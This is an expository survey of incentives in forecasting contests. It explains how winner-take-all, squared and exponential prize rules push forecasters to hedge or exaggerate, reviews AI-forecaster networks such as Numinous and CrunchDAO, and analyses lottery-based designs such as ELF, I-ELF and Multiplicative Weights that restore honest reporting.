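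A contestant in the lead has the opposite incentive. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a tournament that the mathematics department at York held during the 2010 football World Cup. Contestants submitted probabilities for a win, draw or loss in each match, in rounds as the tournament went on. With a few games left, MacKay was leading and the head of department was second. To protect the lead, MacKay switched to much more cautious probabilities than the ones MacKay had calculated, and then noticed that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which the head of department had been using all along. By hedging, MacKay was nearly copying the closest rival, which is the safest thing a leader can do because two contestants with identical forecasts can't change places.

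MacKay won by 0.002 per match, or about 0.13 points over 64 matches. Under the York scoring, a forecast of 50% for a win, 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss receives a penalty of 0.19 if the team wins and 0.49 if it loses. That difference of 0.30 from a single match is more than twice MacKay's winning margin.

Both incentives appear, for example, when two contestants have one question left, each believes it has a 70% chance of resolving yes, and the leader is 0.05 Brier points ahead.

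- **Both report 70%:** The two contestants score the same, so the leader wins for certain.
- **The trailing contestant reports 100%:** If the event happens, it gains 0.09 on a leader who reported 70% and takes the prize. Its chance of winning rises from zero to 70%. Any report above 80% would do as well.
- **The leader expects this and reports 80%:** If the event happens, the trailing contestant gains only 0.04, which isn't enough. If it doesn't happen, the trailing contestant falls further behind. The leader is safe again.
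- **The trailing contestant expects that and reports 70% after all:** If the event doesn't happen, the leader's penalty is 0.64 and the trailing contestant's is 0.49. The trailing contestant wins, with a 30% chance.

Each contestant's best report depends on what they expect the other to report. Here, the leader hedges by moving their report away from 50%. Hedging makes a report more cautious only when the rivals' reports are more cautious.

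After 2014 the York department switched to the log score. Some players still put all their probability on one outcome near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity. This was rational for anyone who cared only about winning, since a catastrophic score earns the same as second place. MacKay concludes that contestants must submit all their forecasts in advance. That stops them from reacting to the standings, but it wouldn't have stopped Landgraf, who worked from a prediction of what the other contestants would submit.

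### Luck in a contest with many questions

Sempere observes that prizes for the top few forecasters distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. This seems to imply that a long enough contest would eliminate the problem, because over many questions luck averages out, the best forecaster comes out ahead, and tricks that lower the expected score should no longer help anyone win.

Monroe and colleagues call this belief folklore and cite Aldous's *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2021) as an example. Aldous writes that it is best to be honest "in the long run", but that sentence is about the expected score, for which it is correct. At the end of the article, Aldous accepts that contestants who only want to win should not report truthfully.

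The article's main finding is another reason to doubt the folklore. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The most accurate contestant reported the true probabilities. The least accurate missed each one by 30 percentage points, too high or too low at random, and the others were spread evenly in between. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant tended to win, as expected. A contestant with no error beat one with a 10-point error 87% of the time. In the full tournament, however, the very best contestants never won, and the most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy.

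When all 100 events are coin tosses, a perfect forecaster reports 50% on every question and receives a total penalty of exactly 25, whatever happens. A contestant who reports 40% or 60% at random expects a penalty of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster roughly one time in seven. With 20 such contestants, the chance that at least one beats it is about 95%. In a field of 300 with errors of up to 30 points, Aldous expects a winning penalty of around 23. The perfect forecaster can't reach that by reporting honestly, so it would have to gamble on some of the questions to have any chance.

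More questions reduce the role of luck, but slowly. MacKay calculates that a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 coin-toss questions and a 2% chance over 400. By the same arithmetic, a perfect forecaster facing 300 such rivals needs about 1,600 questions to reduce the chance that any of them beats it to 1%.

Aldous's model probably overstates the effect, as Aldous acknowledges, because it assumes that contestants' errors are independent of one another. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them will get a lucky combination. The paradox also weakens when nobody is very accurate. When Aldous gave even the best contestant an error of 5 points or more, better forecasters became more likely to win, but the winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one might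 expect.

### A leader who hedges in a contest of any length

Aldous's contestants make honest mistakes. Monroe and colleagues ask how a contestant should report if it wants only to win, and they study a case in which the best forecaster is far better than the rest. In each event, one outcome is more likely, say with a 90% chance. One forecaster always knows which outcome that is. The others know nothing and believe each outcome has a 50% chance. The forecaster with the lowest total Brier penalty wins.

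Suppose the rivals honestly report 50%, so each gets a penalty of 0.25 on every event. The informed forecaster can report 90% for the more likely side, or hedge by reporting 70%, halfway towards the rivals. The result depends on how many events are upsets, in which the less likely side comes true.

| Share of upsets | Average penalty, reporting 90% | Average penalty, reporting 70% | Rivals' average penalty |
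|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 35% | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 45% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

If 10% of the events are upsets, as expected, the honest report scores better, but both reports win easily. If 35% are upsets, only the hedged report wins. A forecaster who reports r for the likelier side beats rivals who report 50% as long as the share of upsets is below 0.75 − r/2. That limit is 30% for an honest report of 90% and 40% for a hedged report of 70%. Hedging therefore makes the informed forecaster more likely to win, because it worsens the score when the forecaster would win anyway and improves it when the forecaster might lose.

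Monroe and colleagues prove the general result geometrically. They treat a contestant's reports on m events as a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the outcomes as one of the cube's corners. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance between the two, so the contestant whose point is nearest to the correct corner wins. The rivals' points are at the centre of the cube, equally far from every corner. The informed forecaster's honest point lies towards the most likely corner, and the hedged report is halfway between that point and the centre. If there are few upsets, the hedged report is closer than the centre to the correct corner, so it wins. If there are many, it is closer than the honest point to the correct corner, so it wins whenever the honest report would have. The hedged report therefore wins in every outcome in which the honest one does, and in some others.

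The result also holds if the informed forecaster or the rivals depart slightly from honesty, provided there are enough events. The contest therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone is approximately honest, no matter how many events it includes.

The paper's numerical illustration needs correcting. It states that with a likelier side of 90% and at least 32 events, moving every report by 20 points is better than any strategy within 0.04 of honesty. (The distance is a root-mean-square average over the events.) Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in the extended version that contains the proof, require this tolerance to be smaller than

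½ − √(0.3 × 0.7) − 2/√m.

This quantity is negative with 32 events, becomes positive only at about 2,300, and reaches 0.04 at about 1.3 million. But the condition is stricter than necessary. If we count outcomes directly, we find that the informed forecaster wins a 32-event contest against rivals who report exactly 50% with up to 9 upsets if it is honest and up to 12 if it hedges.

The next table uses the same count to give the informed forecaster's chance of failing to win outright, for an honest report and for one halfway between the honest report and 50%.

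| Contest | Honest | Hedged halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 32 events, likelier side 90% | 0.08% | 0.0006% |
| 100 events, likelier side 60% | 18% | 6% |
| 1,000 events, likelier side 60% | 0.07% | 0.0001% |

In a contest of 100 events, hedging removes two thirds of the informed forecaster's risk of losing when its edge is modest. Over 1,000 events, the same forecaster loses only about one contest in 1,400 if it reports honestly, so hedging can add almost nothing. The folklore is therefore right that the best forecaster has little to gain by misreporting in a long contest, but wrong about the best report, which stays well away from the honest one at any length. Monroe and colleagues note that they chose the more demanding definition of honesty, which concerns the reports themselves and not how much a contestant gains by changing them. That definition is the relevant one for an organiser who wants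 to use the probabilities, because even a tiny gain may lead a contestant to report 70% when it knows the chance is 90%.

With only one event, the hedging disappears. Monroe and colleagues show that in equilibrium the informed forecaster reports 100% for the likelier side, and an uninformed rival picks 0% or 100% at random. If the likelier side has a 90% chance, the informed forecaster wins 70% of the time. If it honestly reported 90% instead, the rival would always be more extreme and would win whenever it had picked correctly, which is half the time. The informed forecaster does worse against more rivals. If nine uninformed rivals each pick 0% or 100% at random, some of them nearly always pick the right side and share its win, so it takes the prize only about 18% of the time.

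Nobody has worked out the equilibrium of a long contest between these extremes, even for this simple case. Monroe and colleagues searched numerically for a way the uninformed forecasters could profit from exaggerating when there are many events. They found none and conjecture that none exists in the limit.

They also conjecture that, even if the reports are far from honest, the prize in such a contest may still go to one of the best forecasters with high probability, provided that the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of contestants. That might satisfy an organiser who is hiring a forecaster, but it would not satisfy one who wants to know the chance of a war.

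### When two contestants are nearly honest

The outcome-dependent weight causes both exaggeration by trailing contestants and hedging by leaders. Take one question in a long contest between two forecasters. From the first forecaster's point of view, its lead on the other questions roughly follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An extra point on this question matters only if the contest is otherwise so close that the point decides it. The height of the bell curve measures how likely that is.

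But the question's own outcome moves the lead, and so it changes the height. If w₁ is the height that applies when the event happens and w₀ the height when it doesn't, the formula for outcome-dependent weights gives the best report for a forecaster who believes q:

p = q w₁ / (q w₁ + (1 − q) w₀).

The heights also depend on p, so the equation has to be solved numerically. The table gives solutions for a forecaster who believes 80% while the rival reports 50%. About 100 coin-toss questions produce a standard deviation of 1 Brier point when the two forecasters' reports differ by 10 percentage points, and about 1,600 such questions produce a standard deviation of 4.

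| Standard deviation of the lead | Behind by two standard deviations | Level | Ahead by two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 81% | 67% |
| 4 | 85% | 80% | 76% |

A forecaster that is well behind needs a high score if the likely outcome occurs, since it will lose anyway if the unlikely one does. A forecaster that is well ahead will win if the likely outcome occurs, so it protects its lead in case the unlikely one does. One that is level has almost no reason to misreport. The gains on a single question are small. In the top row, misreporting raises the trailing forecaster's chance of winning from 3.1% to 3.3% and the leader's from 97.8% to 98.0%. However, a contestant can misreport on every question.

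Monroe and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem. Near the middle of the bell curve, the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score on any one question, and a straight-line transformation keeps a proper score proper. They prove that each of two contestants will report approximately what it believes on every question if three conditions hold:

- **Smoothness:** The contestant's uncertainty about the rival's reports is spread out, so that the chance of winning has no sudden jumps and exact ties are negligible.
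- **Variance:** Whatever the contestant reports, enough uncertainty remains about the difference between the two total scores. Formally, the standard deviation must be at least 4 Brier points.
- **Closeness:** The contestant thinks it has a real chance but not an overwhelming one, roughly between 20% and 80%.

The largest possible misreport then shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

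Monroe and colleagues consider all three conditions quite reasonable for real contests, but the variance and closeness conditions are hard to satisfy together. If the forecasters typically differ by 10 points, the variance condition requires about 1,600 questions, and over that many questions even a small difference in skill becomes decisive. To stay within one standard deviation of each other, the two contestants' expected penalties must differ by no more than 0.0025 per question, which corresponds to typical errors of 10 and 11 percentage points. The constants in the proof are also so loose that, taken literally, they don't rule out even the largest misreport until a contest has more than 25 million questions. The theorem is best read as explaining why close contests favour honesty, and the calculation in the table suggests that the effect appears much sooner. In a contest of 100 questions,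 two evenly matched forecasters should report within about a percentage point of their beliefs, at least on a question like the one in the table.

Monroe and colleagues expect the result to apply to geopolitical tournaments, which have a moderate number of questions, and to data science contests with noisy leaderboards. It is most likely to apply when only two contestants, both strong and of similar ability, are in the running. A larger field breaks the closeness condition even if everyone is equally good, because each contestant has to beat the best of all the others. Six equal contestants each have about a 17% chance of winning, and in a contest the size of Aldous's each would have a third of 1%. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that everyone in such a field should exaggerate, as a forecaster who is behind should. Their theorem covers only two contestants, but they point out that the conjecture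 fits the behaviour of the Kaggle and Astral Codex Ten winners, who exaggerated despite being skilled.

They advise limiting what the leaderboard reveals, because contestants misreport most when they know they are far ahead or far behind. MacKay's rule that everyone submit in advance also removes information about the standings. But contestants will still know how many rivals they face, and often roughly how good those rivals are.

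## Prizes that grow faster than the score

Some organisers compromise between paying forecasters in proportion to their scores and giving everything to the winner. Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each forecaster's peer scores over a tournament, squared the total, and divided the prize pool in proportion to the squares. Forecasters with negative totals get nothing. Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, gives an example with 30 questions and a $1,000 pool. A forecaster who averages +40 wins $762, an equally good one who joins halfway through wins $190, and one who averages +10 wins $48.

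Sylvain also considered paying in proportion to the total, but in past tournaments this would have given everyone a very small share. With squaring, the best forecaster would have received 21% of the pool on average and the top ten 73%. Sylvain compared the options on simplicity, concentration of the prize, the penalty for joining late and the effect of adding easy questions, but not on whether they rewarded honest reporting. The announcement correctly advises forecasters to report their honest beliefs to maximize their total score, but the prize depends on the square of that total.

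### The best report under a squared prize

Let T be a forecaster's total from all its other questions, and suppose that one question remains. The forecaster believes q and reports p. Its score on the question is s₁ if the event happens and s₀ if it doesn't. Metaculus calls the squared total the forecaster's take, and its expected value is

q × max(T + s₁, 0)² + (1 − q) × max(T + s₀, 0)².

Under the log score, raising p increases s₁ at the rate 1/p and decreases s₀ at the rate 1/(1 − p). If both possible totals are positive, the two effects balance when

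p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × (T + s₁)/(T + s₀).

The odds to report are therefore the honest odds multiplied by the ratio of the two possible totals. Each total weights its outcome, because an extra point adds more to the prize when the forecaster's total is already high.

Suppose the forecaster believes 80%, all its peers report 70%, and reports must lie between 1% and 99%. The table uses natural-log scores, so a total of 1 corresponds to 100 points on Metaculus.

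| Total so far (T) | Best report | Expected take, reporting 80% | Expected take, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.014 | 0.285 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 99% | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| 3 | 84.5% | 9.20 | 9.23 |
| 10 | 81% | 100.56 | 100.57 |

With T = 10, an honest report leads to a total of 10.13 or 9.59. These totals are so close that the weights hardly differ. The best report is 81%, which raises the expected prize by only 0.005% over an honest report.

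With T = 1, a forecaster that reports more than 89% loses its whole total if the event doesn't happen. It can't lose more than that, so the log score's heavy penalty for false certainty no longer deters it from going higher. Reporting 99% would still raise its total if the event happens.

With T = 0, the forecaster earns nothing from a loss of any size, so only the chance and size of a win matter. Its peers already lean towards "yes", so reporting 99% gains only 0.35 on them if the event happens, while reporting 1% gains 1.19 if it doesn't. Squaring these gains makes the second prize about 12 times as large as the first. The forecaster believes "yes" has an 80% chance, so the second win is only a quarter as likely, but reporting 1% still earns a prize about three times as large on average.

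In this example, the best report switches from 1% to 99% at a total of about 0.5 and drops back to a mild exaggeration at about 2.5. When the total T is large, a forecaster who believes q should shift its report by roughly q(1 − q)/T times the gap between its log odds and its peers'. The shift is away from the peers' report, which can make the forecast less extreme. If the peers report 90% instead of 70%, a forecaster who believes 80% and has a total of 10 should report 78.6%.

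### How many questions are enough

Metaculus describes its squared rule as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. This holds for good forecasters, because their totals grow as they answer more questions. Someone who averages +20 has a total of 6 after 30 questions, and their best report in the example above is 82%. After 100 questions, their total is 20 and their best report is 80.5%.

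An average forecaster's expected total stays at zero however many questions there are, but the argument still works early in the tournament, when the final total is uncertain. Each total in the formula then becomes an average over the possible final totals, with negative ones counted as zero. If 100 other questions are still open and the forecaster's score on each typically varies by 50 Metaculus points, its best report in the example is 83%. The incentive to gamble returns near the end if the forecaster's total is clearly close to zero.

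In an April 2024 version of the same FAQ, Metaculus limited the claim to the top quarter of forecasters and acknowledged that those near zero might win a tiny amount by making their forecasts more extreme, but the current version leaves this out. The amount is indeed tiny. If the other contestants' takes are those in Sylvain's $1,000 example, the bet on "no" is worth about $1.50 to a forecaster with a total of zero, compared with 8 cents for an honest report. But to make that bet, the forecaster has to submit 1% for an event it thinks is likely, which is a far worse distortion than making an 80% forecast more extreme.

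The questions' independence also matters. Suppose a forecaster has a total of 10 and faces five questions that all depend on whether the same bill passes. Its total will be 10 + 5s, which is five times (2 + s), so it should report as though it had one question and a total of 2. The best report on all five is 99%, which gives an expected take 6% higher than honest reporting does. Metaculus typically changes the weight of questions it considers highly correlated. Giving each of the five a weight of one fifth would bring the best report back to 81%.

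Dividing the pool changes the incentives again, because a forecaster's prize depends on its take divided by the sum of all takes. If the rivals' takes add up to R, a forecaster with total x receives x²/(x² + R) of the pool. This curve bends upwards until the share reaches 25% and then flattens out, so forecasters with less than a quarter of the pool gain from risk and those with more gain from caution. If the rivals' takes are fixed, the leader in Sylvain's example, which has 76% of the pool, should report 78.7% when it believes 80% and its peers report 70%. The average winner's share in Sylvain's calculations is 21%, close to the 25% at which the two incentives cancel.

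A cut-off for small prizes creates a stronger incentive to exaggerate. To limit administrative costs, Metaculus pays no prizes below $50 in tournaments that end after 1 June 2025, and redistributes the money to forecasters with higher scores. Under this rule, the forecaster with $48 in the earlier example would get nothing. Suppose it has one more question, again believes the event has an 80% chance, and its peers report 70%. An honest report brings its prize to about $52 if the event happens and to nothing if it doesn't, for an average of $41. A report of 99%, the most extreme allowed, also wins nothing if the event doesn't happen, but it wins $59 if it does, for an average of $47. Without the cut-off, the forecaster's best report would be only a mild exaggeration.

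### The older exponential rule

Sempere and Lawsen objected in 2021 that Metaculus tournaments encouraged forecasters to distort their probabilities to reach the few paid places. Sharing the prize pool among all forecasters removes that cutoff, but if prizes rise steeply with score, forecasters can still have much the same incentive to distort.

Metaculus used such a curve before it adopted squaring. Metaculus (2022) defined a forecaster's take as their coverage, the share of the time they had a forecast in place, multiplied by e raised to their total Relative score. Because the Relative score is logarithmic, each question multiplies the take by the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the median forecast gave. Someone who reports 80% when the median is 40% therefore doubles their take if the event happens. In the worked example, which has three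 human forecasters and a bot that copies the median, the best forecaster wins $779 of a $1,000 pool, and one who scores worse than the median still wins $108.

Metaculus called the original version of this rule incentive-compatible because it came from Kelly betting, a method of choosing stakes that maximizes the expected logarithm of a gambler's wealth. MacKay shows that for a bet at even odds, the Kelly bettor's expected growth rate equals the difference between the two sides' log scores. A forecaster with a small share of the pool should therefore report honestly if it wants to maximize the expected logarithm of its prize, but not if it wants the most money on average.

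With the same beliefs as before and the median at 70%, an honest report of 80% multiplies the take by 1.14 if the event happens and by 0.67 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.05. A report of 99% multiplies it by 1.41 or 0.03, for an average of 1.14. The expected take is linear in the report p, so whenever the forecaster's belief is above the median, the highest report allowed maximizes it. The forecaster's existing total multiplies both possible takes by the same amount, so a growing total doesn't make a good forecaster more honest under the exponential rule, as it does under the squared rule.

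Few people would keep reporting 99% for long. Over many such questions, honest reporting typically increases winnings by 2.6% per question, while reporting 99% reduces them by a third. The high average from reporting 99% comes from a small chance of enormous winnings, and nobody can win more than the whole pool.

The exponential rule also concentrated prizes. Sylvain notes that with enough questions, it gives all the money to one person. In past tournaments, the best forecaster received 41% of the pool on average, and in some, a single user won more than 90%. This discouraged people who fell behind early. Sylvain considered softening the exponential by applying it to the average score instead of the total, but the versions that concentrated the prize enough were too harsh on latecomers. Someone who missed the first tenth of a tournament would have lost more than half their prize.

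### A network that pays AI forecasters

Infinite Games, now called Numinous, has paid AI forecasters under several of these rules. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency for supplying AI services. Some participants, called miners, originally ran models that submitted probabilities for events such as those on Polymarket. Others, called validators, scored the forecasts.

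Taostats' *testnet 101* (2024) records the rules of a March 2024 trial version. Miners earned the amount by which their Brier score beat that of the Polymarket price, and negative results counted as zero. If that floor applied to each event, a miner who agreed with a price of 60% would earn nothing by reporting 60%. Reporting 100% would earn 0.16 if the event happened, for an average of 0.096, and reporting 0% would earn 0.36 if it didn't, for an average of 0.144. As in the example with T = 0, the miner would do best by betting on the less likely outcome. The project pointed out that someone could run two miners, each certain of the opposite outcome, so that one of them always won. It relied on the registration fee and a limit of 192 miners to discourage this.

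In a later set of rules, apparently from mid-2024, Infinite Games dropped the comparison with the market. It averaged each miner's Brier scores over time, giving earlier forecasts more weight, and combined this average with a measure of how the miner compared with other miners.

Infinite Games next adopted the peer score. In rules from a repository that its owner archived in December 2025, it labelled the Brier score "legacy" and added up each miner's peer scores over a moving window of recent events. Miners with positive totals shared the rewards in proportion to the squares of those totals, and miners with negative totals received nothing. Metaculus uses the same formula, but its tournaments end, while a miner in a moving window always has other events that count towards its total. An established miner with a high total therefore had little reason to misreport. New miners had the most to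 gain from gambling on a squared prize because they started with zeros for earlier events.

TAO Daily's *Numinous Uses Competing AI Agents to Predict the Future Better Than Humans* dates the name change to late 2025 and the launch of a new forecasting arena to late October. Miners now submitted the code of a forecasting agent, and validators ran it. The design called for winner-take-all rewards to maximise competition between miners. It also required agents to forecast the same events, so miners could no longer select favourable questions by skipping the others. But a prize for the top agent alone brings back the incentives to exaggerate and hedge.

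By 2026 the *Numinous Crunch Challenge*, a contest on the modelling-competition platform CrunchDAO, offered another route into the network. It gives Brier scores 55% of the total weight and the quality of the agent's written reasoning 45%. A language model grades the reasoning, partly on how it leads to the final probability, and under the rules agents that simply relay market prices will lose marks. This kind of grade can distort the forecast if it depends on the probability itself. Suppose a grader gave 0.02 more for each ten percentage points by which a forecast exceeded the market price, and the grade counted as much as the Brier score. The best report would then be ten percentage points above the agent's belief.

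CrunchDAO says on its *Numinous* page that the Brier score is strictly proper and that "no gaming is possible". That is true of the score on a single resolved event, but the payouts follow a different rule. In the reward phase that began on 25 May 2026, an agent had to beat a benchmark and rank in the top ten to earn anything. This gives an agent in eleventh place a reason to take risks and one just inside the top ten a reason to protect its place. CrunchDAO reduces the role of luck by requiring at least 200 events for the general ranking and using the most recent 600.

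Participants may also run two agents but are paid only for the better one, so they benefit from making the agents disagree. Over 600 coin-toss events, the better agent's expected score is highest when one agent forecasts about 51.6% and the other about 48.4%, with the higher forecast assigned at random for each event. The gain is tiny, though it would be larger over fewer events.

### Clipping the report

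The peer-score version of Infinite Games clipped reports to between 0.1 and 0.99 to avoid log scores of minus infinity. The lower limit may have been a slip for 0.01, which is the limit in CrunchDAO's contest. Taken as written, the 0.1 limit keeps honest reporting optimal, but for rare events other reports score equally well. A miner who believes an event has a 3% chance gets the same score for any report from 0% to 10%, and a lower expected score for anything higher. A reader therefore can't tell whether a submission of 0% reflects a belief of 0%, 3% or 9%.

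Clipping also removes the reward for knowing more about rare events. A miner who has established that the chance is 1% gets the same score as one who guesses 9%, because the network scores both forecasts as 10%. Since the lower limit is 10% and the upper limit is 99%, the wording of a question also affects the score. A miner who is 95% sure that a minister will stay in office can report 95% if the question asks whether the minister will stay. If it asks whether the minister will leave, the network scores the miner's honest answer of 5% as 10%.

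## Contest designs that restore honest reporting

No deterministic contest can make honesty strictly better than misreporting, so an organiser with a single prize has to choose the winner partly by chance. Witkowski and colleagues therefore designed a lottery, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), in which forecasters with better scores have better odds of winning.

### How the lottery works

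For one question and n forecasters, the organiser does the following.

1. Score every report with a strictly proper score that stays between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier penalty.
2. Give each forecaster a starting chance of 1/n.
3. Raise or lower that chance by 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's own score and the average score of the others.
4. Draw the winner using these chances.

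Each forecaster's chance of winning is therefore

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The difference in brackets is never below −1, so no chance is negative. The differences add up to zero, as peer scores do, so the chances add up to one. This is Kilgour and Gerchak's rule with chances of winning in place of money, so an honest report gives a forecaster the best chance of winning, whatever the rivals report or know. Risk aversion doesn't change this, because anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of getting it.

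Take the two forecasters from the winner-take-all example, who believe 80% and 90%, and suppose the second reports honestly.

- **The first reports 80%:** If the event happens, the scores are 0.96 and 0.99, so the first forecaster's chance is 48.5%. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.19, and the chance is 58.5%. By the first forecaster's own belief, its overall chance is 50.5%.
- **The first reports 95%:** Its chance is 50.4% if the event happens and 45.4% if it doesn't, for an overall chance of 49.4%.

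Exaggerating can raise the same forecaster's chance of winning from 20% to 80% when the highest score wins, but lowers it by about one percentage point in the lottery.

The drawback of this design is that accuracy hardly affects who wins. If the true probability is 80%, the first forecaster is exactly right and its rival is ten points off, yet the first wins only 50.5% of the time. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. With 100 forecasters, the limit is 2%, even for someone who is certain and right when everyone else is certain and wrong.

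Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one question, no design that meets four fairly mild conditions picks the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF. The design must vary smoothly with the reports, treat forecasters alike, make honesty strictly optimal and always favour the more accurate forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no such design can use the log score to define accuracy, because the log score has no lower limit.

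### A separate lottery for every question

The simpler of two ways to extend ELF to many questions is to pick one question at random and hold the lottery on that question alone. Honest reporting stays optimal however the questions are related, but the limit of 2/n remains, so asking more questions doesn't help the organiser find the best forecaster.

The other version, I-ELF (independent-event ELF), holds a lottery on every question. The winner of each lottery gets one point, and the forecaster with the most points gets the prize. A forecaster that improves its chance of winning one lottery lowers every rival's chance equally, and that point could decide the contest. It therefore does best by maximizing its chance on each question, which again means reporting honestly.

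This argument holds only if forecasters treat the questions as independent, including in what they expect their rivals to report. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) describes how it can fail. Suppose a forecaster's only rival reports 90% on the first question. The forecaster thinks that if the event doesn't happen, the rival's approach is wrong and the rival will do badly on all the later questions, but that if it does happen, the rival will be almost unbeatable. A point on the first question is then mainly useful if the event doesn't happen, and this outcome-dependent weight, like the earlier ones, means the forecaster should report a lower probability than it believes.

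When the questions are independent, the chance that I-ELF picks the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. The table shows how slowly this happens when one forecaster reports 80% on every question, the other reports 90%, and the true probability is always 80%.

| Questions | Better forecaster wins under I-ELF | Better forecaster wins on total score, if both are honest |
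|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 51% | 62% |
| 100 | 54% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 84% | over 99.9% |

I-ELF needs about 16,000 questions to do as well as the ordinary contest with 100, although the ordinary contest gives forecasters no reason to be honest.

More rivals make the problem worse. Suppose one forecaster is always certain of the right answer, while 99 rivals are always certain of the wrong one. The good forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each rival has a chance of just under 1%. After 100 questions, the good forecaster will have two points on average, but at least one rival will usually have four or more by luck. The good forecaster wins the prize only about 8% of the time after 100 questions, and about 60% of the time after 1,000. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues,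 2021) uses this case to prove that the number of questions I-ELF needs with n forecasters grows at least as fast as n log n.

### Nearly honest, with fewer questions

Frongillo and colleagues propose a contest that needs far fewer questions in a large field, in exchange for slightly weaker incentives. They adapt Follow the Regularized Leader (FTRL), a family of machine-learning algorithms for choosing among advisers. The organiser chooses the forecasters' winning chances to make the winner's expected total score as high as possible, minus a penalty for concentrating those chances on a few people. With a standard choice of penalty, this gives a rule known as Multiplicative Weights:

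chance of winning = e^(η × own total score) / sum of e^(η × total score) over all forecasters.

The organiser chooses η. If it is zero, every forecaster has the same chance of winning, and as it grows the rule approaches the ordinary contest, in which the highest score wins. Metaculus's old exponential prize rule had the same form, with η equal to 1 and the log score in place of the Brier score, and it rewarded extreme reports. A small η and a bounded score prevent this, because the score on any one question then changes a forecaster's chance of winning only slightly and almost linearly.

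Frongillo and colleagues prove that, if η is below ¼, any report more than 4η from a forecaster's belief gives a lower chance of winning than some report closer to that belief, whatever the rivals report. With η = 0.025, no forecaster can benefit from misreporting by more than ten percentage points. The guarantee is only approximate, and it is also narrower than ELF's because the proof assumes that forecasters believe the events are independent and wouldn't change their minds on seeing their rivals' reports.

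The next table shows the tradeoff between honest reporting and picking the best forecaster at different values of η. The second column is for a contest with ten forecasters and 1,000 coin-toss questions. One forecaster reports the true probabilities, and each of the others is always ten percentage points off in a random direction. The third column gives the best report for a forecaster in a large field who believes the probability is 80%, has little chance of winning, and faces rivals who report 50%.

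| η | Chance that the best forecaster wins | Best report for a belief of 80% | Largest misreport the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 12% | 80.2% | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 22% | 81% | 40 points |
| 0.5 | 85% | 85% | no limit |

I-ELF would also pick the best of these ten forecasters about 12% of the time, while choosing the highest total score would pick it 99% of the time if everyone reported honestly. An organiser who relies on the theorem therefore gains nothing over I-ELF in this contest. But the misreports in the third column are much smaller than the theorem allows, so an organiser willing to accept some exaggeration could use a much larger η.

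Multiplicative Weights has a clear advantage when there are more forecasters. With one perfect forecaster and 99 who are always wrong, setting η to 0.025 gives the perfect forecaster an 11% chance of winning after 100 questions and makes a win virtually certain after 1,000.

Frongillo and colleagues also calculate how many questions a contest needs to reliably select a good winner. They measure a forecaster's error as the average squared distance between its beliefs and the true probabilities. The table uses their formulas to show how many questions are needed for 95% confidence that the winner's error is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

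| Forecasters | Highest total score, if all are honest | Multiplicative Weights | I-ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 166,000 | 444,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,440 | 258,000 | 68 million |

The number of questions Multiplicative Weights needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. No design can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with honest forecasters. That factor is large, however, and with ten forecasters I-ELF's guarantee requires fewer questions. The standard is also lax, since with a tolerance of 0.1 a perfect forecaster could lose to one whose probabilities are typically 32 points off. Reducing that error to ten points would multiply every number in the table by 100. These numbers are upper limits from proofs, so fewer questions may be enough in practice.

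A contest needs even more questions when the events are related. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, allow each event to depend strongly on a block of up to b events, such as local elections in the same state. They find that Multiplicative Weights then needs roughly b² times as many questions. For the US House of Representatives, b would be 52, the number of seats in California, so the contest would need about 2,700 times as many questions, but there are only 435 races. With a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem also requires that the results in all other states shift the probability of any one race by less than half a percentage point. A national swing towards one party would easily break that condition.

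### Why organisers rarely use these designs

Monroe and colleagues report that contests designed to restore honest reporting remain rare in practice, and Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no meaningful competition that had used I-ELF or FTRL. Difficulty of implementation doesn't explain this. Witkowski and colleagues point out that an organiser can run either of their lotteries in a spreadsheet. Contestants can see the outcomes of earlier questions while they forecast later ones, as long as the organiser draws no lottery winners until all the reports are in.

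Srinivasan and colleagues see randomness as an important obstacle to using these designs. The contestant at the top of the leaderboard can lose to someone much further down, and a second draw from the same results could produce a different winner. The number of questions required is another obstacle. Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no questions, according to Frongillo and colleagues. Under the same lax standard as in the table, the guarantees would require about 196,000 questions for Multiplicative Weights and 2.3 million for I-ELF.

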